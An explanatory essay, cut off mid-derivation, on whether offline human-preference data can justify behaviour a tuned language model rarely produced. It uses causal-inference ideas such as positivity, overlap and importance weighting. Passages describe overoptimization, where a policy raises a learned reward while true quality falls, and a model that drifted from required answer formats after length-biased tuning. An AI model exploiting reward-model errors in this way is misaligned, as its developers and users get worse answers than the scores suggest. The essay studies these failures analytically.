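# Can offline human feedback justify behavior the base model rarely produced?

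## Preference data, the base model and what it means to justify a behavior

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and a chat assistant answers a prompt by sampling a response from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Next, they train it to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then adjust it using judgments about which of two responses is better, which is called preference tuning.

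Most of those judgments concern responses sampled from an existing model. After tuning, a response can become common even though that model almost never gave it and labelers may never have read it. Whether the judgments support the new behavior depends on where the judged responses came from and what is being claimed about that behavior.

Here, "base model" means the model just before preference tuning, though many writers reserve the term for the network before any fine-tuning. A policy is a model viewed as a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The base model is the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

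### From comparisons to a tuned policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), set the pattern that later projects followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gathered some 33,000 prompts, written by the contractors and by users of OpenAI's interface. For each prompt, OpenAI sampled between four and nine responses and asked a contractor to rank them. Ranking $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

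To turn such comparisons into something a computer can optimize, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of a labeler preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

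If two responses have equal rewards, labelers pick each one half the time, and if the rewards differ by 1.5, they pick the better response 82 percent of the time. The assumption rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to one prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons, so labelers' comparisons can be used to estimate the gap between two rewards, but not the rewards themselves.

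Nobody observes $r^*$. Developers instead fit a reward model $\hat r$, typically a copy of the fine-tuned network with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a number, by choosing the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

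The fitted reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything a labeler saw. It is imprecise even on familiar kinds of text. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6 percent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then tunes the policy to earn high scores from $\hat r$ without straying too far from the base model:

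$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favors responses that the base model found unlikely. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of that. One reason for paying it is overoptimization, a fall in true quality while the learned reward keeps rising. In practice an algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them with $\hat r$, subtracts the penalty and nudges the policy toward the ones that did well. If that process ran to its ideal end, the result would have a simple form:

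$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all responses to the prompt, a number called $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities sum to one.

This formula shows how a modest preference can make a rare response common. Suppose the base model gives a response a probability of one in a million, and $\hat r$ scores it 1.5 above the alternatives, which all score the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Meta used in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the exponential multiplies the response's weight relative to the rest by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, and the ideal tuned policy gives that response 77 percent of the time. But the 1.5 comes from the reward model, and it is only a guess if no labeler ever saw a response of that kind.

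Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the closed form for the reward, which gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry gap, and one can train the policy on the comparisons directly:

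$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The loss has no term for other responses, so their probabilities change only because all responses share the network's parameters and all the probabilities must sum to one.

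Papers use "offline" in different ways. Here, feedback is offline if developers collect a fixed set of labels before tuning and add none while it runs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the distinction the same way. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls RLHF "online" because the policy keeps generating new responses during training, even though the labels used to train the reward model are as fixed as DPO's.

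### Base model, feedback distribution, tuned policy

The formulas above include the base model and the tuned policy but not the feedback distribution $\mu$, from which the responses shown to labelers came. Song and colleagues point out that some theoretical papers set $\mu$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and others let them differ. Rafailov and colleagues had to deal with this difference when they reused a public dataset whose original model was unavailable, so they trained a stand-in for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the preferred responses.

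A response can be rare in the base model and still have many labels. Llama 3's annotators chose between two responses, and could then edit the winner or prompt the model to improve it. The edited version ranked above both originals. Such an edit may be text that no model in the project would have written unaided, but it enters the data with a human judgment.

Offline feedback can also leave out behavior that the model often produces. The Allen Institute for AI tuned the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, on 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the developers took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B, another company's model, and the rejected response from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. None of the responses came from Olmo, so the dataset had no labels for what Olmo itself usually wrote in answer to those prompts. The developers counted the larger model's response as better because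 of the model's size, and nobody judged the pairs individually.

Sampling from the base model does not quite make $\mu$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model family whose developers drew four responses per prompt from their own fine-tuned model with "top-p" set to 0.95. This common setting keeps, at each step, only the most probable tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. Any response that needs a discarded token has probability zero under $\mu$, even though the model gives it a small positive probability. The developers then kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring of the four responses. The theory usually assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws, which is no longer true after this selection.

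The policy starts as the base model but changes during tuning, and the final policy determines which responses the reward model has to score correctly.

### How developers collect preferences now

That movement explains why developers now usually label responses from recent versions of the model they are training. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that as the chat model improved, its responses drifted away from those the reward model had learned from, and that reward accuracy can drop quickly on unfamiliar samples. Meta therefore collected new comparisons from the latest models before each round of tuning, in weekly batches, and ended with about 1.4 million. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected to date but used only the newest batches for DPO, so that the pairs stayed close to the policy being tuned.

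In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that describes practice as of 2026, Lambert reports the same preference for "on-policy" data but notes that people use the term loosely. In reinforcement learning it means data from the exact current policy, while in preference data collection it means data from the current family of models. A small contract with a labeling company, around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and teams expect to discard a good part of the early ones. Lambert also considers preference data collection among the most opaque parts of the pipeline, because no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

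Many teams now replace the human labeler with another model, partly because of cost. The LLM-jp developers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score their candidates. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) also describes using an AI judge, on responses from a pool of models together with the team's own latest checkpoints. Rejected responses came only from the team's own models, while chosen responses could come from anywhere in the pool. It is unknown how far the leading laboratories have gone in replacing human labelers, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

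An AI label is evidence of the judge's preferences, and using it as evidence of human preferences needs separate support. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measured how much more a judge favored responses from its own model family than human labelers did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most pairings. Judges also differ from one another, for instance in whether they favor longer responses (*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, 2026), so the choice of judge partly determines which behavior the data will favor.

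Human labels are an imperfect measure of preferences, though. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer on the spot without holding a settled view. After removing highly inconsistent annotators, they found that the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This problem affects every result that treats $r^*$ as a fixed target.

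Some developers have also stopped trying to make the feedback distribution resemble the base model, as the Olmo 3 pairs show. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but pairing the same responses with much weaker ones improved it. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) similarly found that DPO helped even when the chosen responses came from models no stronger than the one being trained. The useful signal was the contrast within each pair. This is good for the method, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the tuned model can produce responses that resemble neither member of any pair.

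### What "rare" can mean

A response can be rare under the base model, which raises the KL penalty for adopting it, or rare under the feedback distribution, which limits the evidence about it. The second kind of rarity matters for justification because justification depends on evidence, but it too covers quite different situations.

The response may have probability exactly zero under $\mu$. Theorists often assume this never happens. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that labeled responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and that every response has positive probability there. That is reasonable for the raw output of a neural network, but it fails when a sampling rule such as top-p cuts off the tail, or when all the text comes from a different model under such a rule. More comparisons from the same source will then never produce the response.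 In causal inference, the condition that rules out this case is called positivity, which requires that everything one wants to draw conclusions about had some chance of being observed.

A response may also be possible but too improbable to appear in the data. If each draw has probability $p$ of producing a given kind of response, the chance that $n$ comparisons of two draws each contain no example of it is $(1-p)^{2n}$, or roughly $e^{-2np}$. For $p$ of one in a million and 50,000 comparisons, that is about 90 percent. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example takes about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta collected for Llama 2. A single example would provide only one annotator's label, and a second annotator would disagree with such labels about a quarter of the time.

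In the third situation, which is by far the most common, the response is new as a string but familiar in its features. Almost every long response is a new string. If a model chose each of 200 tokens with probability one half, the exact sequence would have a probability of about $10^{-60}$, and no dataset would contain it twice. Requiring labels for exact strings would therefore rule out learning anything. People hope that the new response is built from properties (politeness, correct arithmetic, a refusal where one is due) that labelers did compare in other responses. There is some evidence for this. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found through informal probing that the tuned model sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

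### What feedback might justify

To say that feedback justifies a new behavior produced by tuning means, at minimum, that the new response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is preferred to the base model's typical response $y'$, so that $r^*(x,y) > r^*(x,y')$. With enough direct comparisons of the two responses, one can count votes and hardly need the Bradley-Terry model. If there are no direct comparisons, the claim rests entirely on whatever connects the new response to labeled ones.

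A developer usually wants to know whether the tuned policy is better on average than the reference policy. Huang and colleagues define the value of a policy as $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}[r^*(x,y)]$, its true reward averaged over prompts and its own responses, so average improvement means $J(\pi) > J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A preference for one response does not establish this, because the average also depends on how large the gains and losses are, how often the tuned policy gives each response, and what it does on prompts where nobody checked. Comparisons also leave a constant in each prompt's rewards unknown, but that constant cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from the other's.

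The best evidence for an average improvement often comes from outside the offline data. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. The original comparisons had not shown this. Ouyang and colleagues learned it by tuning the model and then paying people to judge its new outputs on prompts from customers who were not in the training set.

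A certificate is an even stronger claim. It places a bound on the tuned policy's risk, with a given confidence and under listed assumptions. For example, the bound might be that the policy gives dangerous instructions on fewer than one prompt in 10,000. Average reward can rise while such a risk gets worse. If tuning raises the reward for 99.9 percent of responses by 0.5 and lowers it for the remaining 0.1 percent by 20, average reward still rises by about 0.48.

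*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a harmless version of this problem. Its DPO pairs were built so that the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one. After tuning, the larger of its two models improved from 61.90 to 64.17 on average across the benchmarks, but its score on questions about Hong Kong law fell from 89.29 to 77.38. The instructions for those questions asked for a bare option letter, and 29 of the model's 84 responses no longer began with one. The pairs had rewarded length but not following the format. If the model had stopped following a safety rule instead, the same average gain would not be reassuring.

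Certificates also need an absolute standard for their risk bounds, which comparisons don't provide. As Lambert notes, the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. In Llama 2's safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35 percent of pairs, and labelers still had to pick a winner. Meta could report that figure only because it had asked for a separate safe or unsafe label for each response.

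## Positivity: when feedback identifies a preference at all

Even the weakest of these claims, that people prefer a new response to a typical one, can be about judgments nobody made. Causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would have happened under a different action, has conditions under which we can use existing data to answer such questions. Much of the trouble with rare behavior comes from the failure of one of these conditions, positivity.

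### A comparison as an experiment

*The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) considers a study in which every patient has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without it. Each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so the researcher sees only one of the two. Rosenbaum and Rubin write that estimating the effect of a treatment is, in a sense, a missing data problem.

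*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same scheme to human feedback. The treatment is the prompt and the pair of responses shown to the labeler. The outcome is the label $L$, which is 1 if the labeler prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Each labeler has a potential outcome $L(x; y, y')$ for every prompt and pair that could have come up, including those the labeler never saw. The average over people, $\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]$, is the share who would choose $y$ over $y'$ if everyone judged that pair.

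Three conditions are enough to learn this share from the data. Consistency means that the recorded label is the labeler's potential outcome for the pair on the screen, $L = L(X;Y,Y')$. It would fail if, say, people's answers depended on which pairs they had judged just before. Unconfoundedness means that $L(x;y,y')$ is independent of $(X,Y,Y')$, so that knowing which pair a labeler saw tells you nothing about that labeler's tastes. Positivity means that every prompt and pair had some chance of coming up, $0 < P(X=x, Y=y, Y'=y') < 1$. Under these conditions,

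$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\, Y=y,\, Y'=y'].$$

The left side is a hypothetical vote by everyone, and the right side is the actual vote among people who saw the pair. The two are equal because, by unconfoundedness, the people who saw the pair have the same average potential outcome as everyone else, so conditioning on having seen it leaves the left side unchanged. This step requires positivity, since an average conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. By consistency, those people's potential outcomes are the labels they gave, which gives the right side.

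Rosenbaum and Rubin had already combined the last two conditions under the name "strongly ignorable" treatment assignment, for two treatments and within groups of similar patients. A randomized trial satisfies both conditions because it assigns treatments by a known random mechanism that gives every patient a chance of each. Preference data can come close to this. A developer who samples responses from its own model can compute the exact probability of each one, which most epidemiologists cannot do for their patients' treatments. But the probabilities are unknown if the responses came from another company's closed model, and nobody randomizes the prompts that users type.

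Nothing so far depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Adding it turns the share $q$ of votes for $y$ into a reward gap:

$$r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y') = \sigma^{-1}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If labelers have different tastes, $q$ averages over them and may describe no group well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that this averaging amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each response by how often it wins against the alternatives, so the ranking can depend on which alternatives the dataset includes.

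### Rewards that no data can separate

If positivity fails, there is a short proof that the labels alone cannot settle the preference. Take any reward function $r_1$ and a response $y^*$ to some prompt $x$ with $\mu(y^* \mid x) = 0$. Define $r_2$ to equal $r_1$ everywhere except at $y^*$, where

$$r_2(x,y^*) = r_1(x,y^*) + c.$$

The probabilities of drawing the prompts and responses don't depend on the reward, so the likelihood of a dataset $D$ depends on the reward only through the labels:

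$$P(D \mid r) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

The response $y^*$ never appears as an answer to $x$ in $D$, so each factor is the same under $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the two likelihoods are equal for every $n$. A Bayesian who starts out thinking $r_1$ twice as likely as $r_2$ will still think so after a billion comparisons from the same source. This holds for any value of $c$, including $c = 10$, which may make $y^*$ the best available response, and $c = -10$, which may make it the worst.

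*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* has a small example of the same failure. A patient's initial state is 0 or 1, and treatment adds 1 to it. In the data, nobody receives treatment. A rule that predicts no change for untreated patients and a final state of 0 for treated ones fits these data perfectly, but if a new policy treats everyone, the rule is wrong for every patient.

A reward model will still output a score for $y^*$, but many functions fit the labels equally well, and the network's architecture, its earlier training and the optimizer determine which one it learns. That function may well be a good one. The proof depends on both $r_1$ and $r_2$ being allowed, and an added assumption, such as that responses with the same relevant features have the same reward, may rule one of them out. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the corresponding weaker condition latent positivity.)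 But the assumption then connects the labels to the new response, and the labels can't confirm that it holds there.

Luckily, one does not need coverage of all possible text. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives a more general form of positivity, in which any treatment that can occur under the new policy must also have been possible in the study. For responses, this means

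$$\pi(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(y \mid x) > 0.$$

The ideal tuned policy, proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives zero probability to any response the base model cannot produce. Positivity would hold automatically if $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ were the same distribution. The dangerous responses are those that the base model can produce but the labeling process could not, for example because top-p sampling cut them off. An arbitrary $c$ of 1.5 in the learned reward for these responses multiplies their weight by 3.3 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

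### Linking a new response to familiar ones

Comparisons fix only differences in reward, so identifying the preference between $y^*$ and a particular familiar response depends on whether a chain of comparisons connects them. Giving $y^*$ a chance of being labeled does not by itself guarantee such a chain.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make this exact for a single prompt with a finite list of responses. Draw each response as a point and join two points if labelers compared them. Write $e_a$ for the vector with a 1 in position $a$ and zeros elsewhere. The information in $n$ comparisons is then summarized by the matrix

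$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_{a_i} - e_{b_i})(e_{a_i} - e_{b_i})^\top,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the responses in comparison $i$. This is the graph's Laplacian. Multiplying it by the all-ones vector always gives zero, which is the familiar fact that adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. If the graph is connected, this is the only such direction, and fixing the average reward at zero determines all the others. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant, and the data leave the gap between any response in one piece and any response in another completely open.

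Suppose labelers choose B over A 60 percent of the time and C over B 70 percent of the time. Nobody has compared A with C, but the reward gaps add up to $0.41 + 0.85 = 1.25$, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that labelers would choose C over A 78 percent of the time. Now suppose labelers also compared D with E, but compared neither with A, B, or C. More votes between D and E can't show whether D is better than A. Comparing C with D would make it possible to estimate the reward gap between any two of the five.

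This is weaker than the positivity condition of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, which requires that every pair have a chance of being compared directly. But it relies on the Bradley-Terry model being right along the whole chain. If people prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, the first two preferences would wrongly imply, with high confidence, that people prefer C to A.

The link also needs enough votes. Near an even split, a reward gap estimated from $m$ votes has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.2 for 100 votes and 1.0 for four. A gap of 1.0 is the difference between an even split and a 73 percent preference. If only four votes connect D and E to A, B and C, every comparison between the two groups has at least that much error.

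In real preference data, the graph of comparisons between exact responses is mostly disconnected. If each of 100,000 comparisons uses two new long responses, the graph has 100,000 separate components, each with one vote. InstructGPT's rankings did slightly better because each connected several responses to the same prompt. But a new response to that prompt would still be disconnected from the rest, and only an assumption about shared features could link it to them.

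### Impossible responses and improbable ones

The proof above concerns responses that could never have appeared. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Continuous Interventions through Data-Adaptive Strategies* (2025) calls this a structural violation of positivity. In a practical violation, the treatment was possible but does not occur in the data. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, describe a structural violation as a problem of identifiability, because even infinite data would not determine the answer, and a practical violation as a problem of estimability, because the available data are too sparse.

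You can't tell which kind you have from the dataset alone. Zivich and colleagues give a table in which all 15 people in one subgroup received the treatment. Perhaps people in that subgroup always do. But even if each had a 1 percent chance of going untreated, all 15 would be treated 86 percent of the time. To decide between the two, you need to know how people came to be treated.

Developers are in an unusually good position here, at least with their own models, because they know whether they used top-p sampling and can compute whether it would have discarded any token of a particular response. Structural violations of positivity are also less fundamental for text than in medicine. One of Zivich and colleagues' examples is the effect of pregnancy on heart disease across the whole US population, many of whom cannot become pregnant. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it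 is philosophically difficult even to think about the counterfactual outcome in such cases. A response that a sampler could not produce does not raise this difficulty, because anyone can type it out and show it to a labeler.

More data can remedy practical violations, but rare behavior requires a great deal of it. Doubling the number of comparisons in the earlier example from 50,000 to 100,000 only lowers the chance of missing a one-in-a-million kind of response from about 90 percent to about 82 percent. Measuring the win rate of such responses to within about ten percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes roughly 100 votes on them, and a developer would need about 50 million comparisons to expect that many.

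Zivich and colleagues add that more data may not fix a practical violation if the conditions vary continuously, as prompts nearly do, because no two people then match exactly. The alternative is to fill the gaps from neighboring cases with a statistical model, which requires assuming that the model is right. Flexible machine learning still needs such an assumption. On their table, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) gave sensible answers when each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it could estimate the chance of one of the two treatments as zero, which made the analysis divide by zero.

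Poorly covered responses can mislead tuning even when they appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. When they used a rule that discounted poorly covered responses, the shortfall shrank as comparisons accumulated.

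### Reweighting old votes

If positivity does hold, there is a way to evaluate a new policy from old labels without fitting a reward model at all. Suppose both responses in each pair are independent draws from the base model, so that $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a developer wants to know how often the tuned policy's response would beat the base model's. The importance-weighted estimate goes through all $2n$ responses in the data, counts the wins, and weights each win by how much more often the tuned policy gives that response:

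$$\hat W = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{2n} \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x_j)}{\mu(y_j \mid x_j)}\,\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is 1 if response $j$ won its comparison and 0 if it lost. A response appears in the data with probability $\mu$ and gets the weight $\pi/\mu$, so its average contribution is proportional to $\pi$, and the estimate is right on average. Epidemiologists call this inverse probability weighting. If the policy can give responses that have zero probability under $\mu$, the estimate silently omits any wins they would have had.

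In the earlier example, the base model gives one response a probability of one in a million, and the ideal tuned policy gives it 77 percent. Suppose now that its reward really is 1.5 higher than that of the other responses, which are all equally good. The tuned policy's true win rate is then about 74 percent. The rare response has a weight of about 766,000, and every other response has a weight of 0.23.

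In 82 percent of datasets with 100,000 comparisons, the rare response never appears. The estimate then rests on the ordinary responses alone and is about 0.12, so the tuned policy appears to lose most comparisons. If the rare response appears once and wins, that one vote adds 3.8 and brings the estimate close to 4, although a win rate cannot exceed 1. These errors cancel on average across many datasets, but a developer has only one dataset to work with.

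The rare response adds about $\pi^2/\mu$ times its chance of winning to the variance, or roughly 480,000 per draw. All the other responses together add about 0.01. The true standard error of the estimate is therefore about 1.5, even though the quantity being estimated must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 96 million comparisons.

Worse, the standard error usually calculated from the data doesn't reveal any of this. If the rare response is absent, the remaining votes vary little, and the calculated standard error is about 0.0003. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, warn that sparse data may increase bias with or without an increase in variance. The average weight is a useful check here. It should be 1 but is 0.23, which shows that 77 percent of the tuned policy's behavior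 is missing from the data. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to stabilize such estimates, would hide the problem by giving a plausible-looking 50 percent.

Another common remedy is to cap large weights. Capping may reduce variability but can increase bias, according to *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a study of this kind of weighting in medical survival data. With a cap of 1,000, the estimate in the example would be about 0.12 whether the rare response appeared once or not at all.

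A better formula would not fix the method. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, recall a known lower limit on the variance of an average treatment effect estimate. It applies to any well-behaved estimator that assumes nothing about the shape of the outcomes. This limit has the probability of treatment in its denominator, so it grows without bound as that probability approaches zero.

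### Why long responses make overlap harder

For that reason, statisticians usually assume strict overlap, in which the probability of treatment stays between some $\eta$ and $1 - \eta$ for everyone. D'Amour and colleagues show that with many variables per person, this assumption is far more demanding than it looks. Additional variables make it easier to predict which treatment a person received, and strict overlap fails when that prediction is nearly perfect.

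Their argument applies to text if tokens replace the variables. In an equal mix of responses from the tuned policy and the feedback distribution, the probability that the tuned policy wrote a given response is $\pi/(\pi + \mu)$. Strict overlap with $\eta = 0.1$ keeps this probability between 10 and 90 percent, or equivalently, the density ratio $\pi/\mu$ between 1/9 and 9. No classifier could then tell the two sources apart with more than 90 percent accuracy.

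It also limits the KL divergence between them, in either direction, to

$$(1 - 2\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} \approx 1.76.$$

This limit is the same for a response of any length. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the tokens before it, and none of these terms can be negative. The divergence can therefore average only 0.009 per token in a 200-token response, and 0.002 in a 1,000-token response. The tuned policy in the example above has a KL divergence of about 10 from the base model, which is far above the limit.

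Small changes to the policy are enough to break the condition. If tuning makes each token of a response 5 percent more probable, the density ratio is about 17,000 after 200 tokens and above $10^{21}$ after 1,000. A person might hardly notice the difference in style, but if responses are treated as exact strings, the old labels contain almost no usable evidence about the new policy's long responses.

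Learning from text may still be possible, because the result applies only to estimation that assumes no structure. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if outcomes depend on the many variables only through some short summary, overlap in that summary can be enough. For example, a reward might depend on a response only through its accuracy and tone. But one has to know the right summary or learn it from the same limited data.

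### Trimming and the question it answers

Researchers who find poor overlap often drop the cases that cause it. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) works out which cases to drop for the most precise estimate. For a wide range of distributions, a good approximation is to drop every case whose estimated probability of treatment is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A longer working version, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), applies the method to a well-known dataset on labor market programs. The method dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 cases and, by the paper's calculations, cut the variance by a factor of 160,000.

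The result is an estimate for the remaining 312 people, who may not be the people the study set out to learn about. The researchers acknowledge this and say they have no intrinsic interest in the subpopulation that the rule selects. They defend the estimate partly by noting that sometimes one only wants to know whether a treatment harms or benefits at least some group. That defense can also work for language models, since a developer learns something useful if a tuned policy does worse on prompts and responses that the data cover well.

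Trimming is useless for justifying new behavior, though, because it removes that behavior from the comparison. In the running example, the rule discards the rare response, whose density ratio is 766,000, and keeps the ordinary ones, whose ratio is 0.23. Among the ordinary responses, the tuned policy and the base model do equally well. This result is precise and correct, but it covers only 23 percent of what the tuned policy does. Extending it to the rest requires assuming that the effect is the same everywhere, which is false in this example.

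For long texts, trimming may leave little data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of responses kept is at most the error rate of the best possible classifier for telling tuned responses from base responses, divided by the cutoff. If a classifier is right 99 percent of the time, a cutoff of 0.1 keeps at most a tenth of the responses. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it keeps at most a hundredth.

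Petersen and colleagues describe all such remedies as moving away from the original question to one the data can answer. One can also change the policy so that it departs from the base model only where there are labels, or settle for upper and lower bounds on the original quantity (partial identification). For deciding whether to release a model, changing the policy seems better than trimming, because the answer then applies to the model people will use.

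### Who writes the prompt

Even perfect overlap is not enough if the people who judge one kind of response differ from those who judge another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that this easily happens when people write their own prompts and then judge the answers, which is a common way to collect preferences. In their example, some labelers are medical experts who ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon, and tend to like it because of their work. Their expertise affects both the pairs they see and the labels they give, so unconfoundedness fails.

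Suppose experts are 10 percent of users and prefer a jargon-filled response to a plain one 80 percent of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30 percent of the time. If experts cast 90 percent of the votes on such pairs, jargon gets 75 percent of the votes, though it would get only 35 percent if all users voted. Positivity holds because both groups had a good chance of seeing every pair, but more data of the same kind would still give an estimate near 75 percent.

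Whether 75 percent is wrong depends on who will read the answers. If experts also ask 90 percent of these questions after release, 75 percent is the right number for that audience. The reward model does damage when it learns that jargon is good and the policy uses jargon with everyone.

One fix is to assign prompts to labelers at random. Another is to record who the labelers are and analyze each group separately, but then positivity has to hold within each group, which becomes less likely with every further detail about the labelers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters with a public dataset in which labelers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two parts have very different prompts because some were written by people looking for help and others by people looking for harmful behavior. An earlier project had added synthetic labels for the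 missing combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how closely the labeler's objective matched the type of prompt.

The reward models were given the objective that each label reflected, so the confounder was not hidden. When prompt type and objective matched perfectly, as in the original data, the models did well on new pairs with the same combinations. On other combinations, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to prompts from the harmlessness part, accuracy was just below 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two of the three designs were meant to handle this problem, but they failed too. One predicted each objective separately, and the other also discouraged the network from encoding the prompt type. Both designs helped once the training data included some mismatched examples, and all three models improved as more were added.

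## Coverage coefficients: how error grows with distance from the data

Positivity is a yes-or-no condition, and the one-in-a-million response from the earlier example meets it even though most datasets contain no vote on it. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who study how to choose a policy from data that another policy collected, instead use a graded measure called a coverage coefficient, which grows as the new policy moves away from the data. This coefficient and a reward model's error on the kind of responses people labeled together set an upper limit on the model's average error on the new policy's responses.

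### Measuring the distance

The simplest coefficient is the largest density ratio, taken over all prompts and responses:

$$C_{\max}(\pi) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

It is infinite when positivity fails. It also depends entirely on the single most extreme response, even if the policy hardly ever gives it. Huang and colleagues therefore work with the average ratio under the new policy:

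$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

(They write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\mu$.) This average can't exceed $C_{\max}$. A little algebra relates it to a standard measure of distance between distributions. Averaging $\pi/\mu$ under $\pi$ is the same as averaging $(\pi/\mu)^2$ under $\mu$. Under $\mu$ the ratio itself averages 1, so its mean square is 1 plus its variance:

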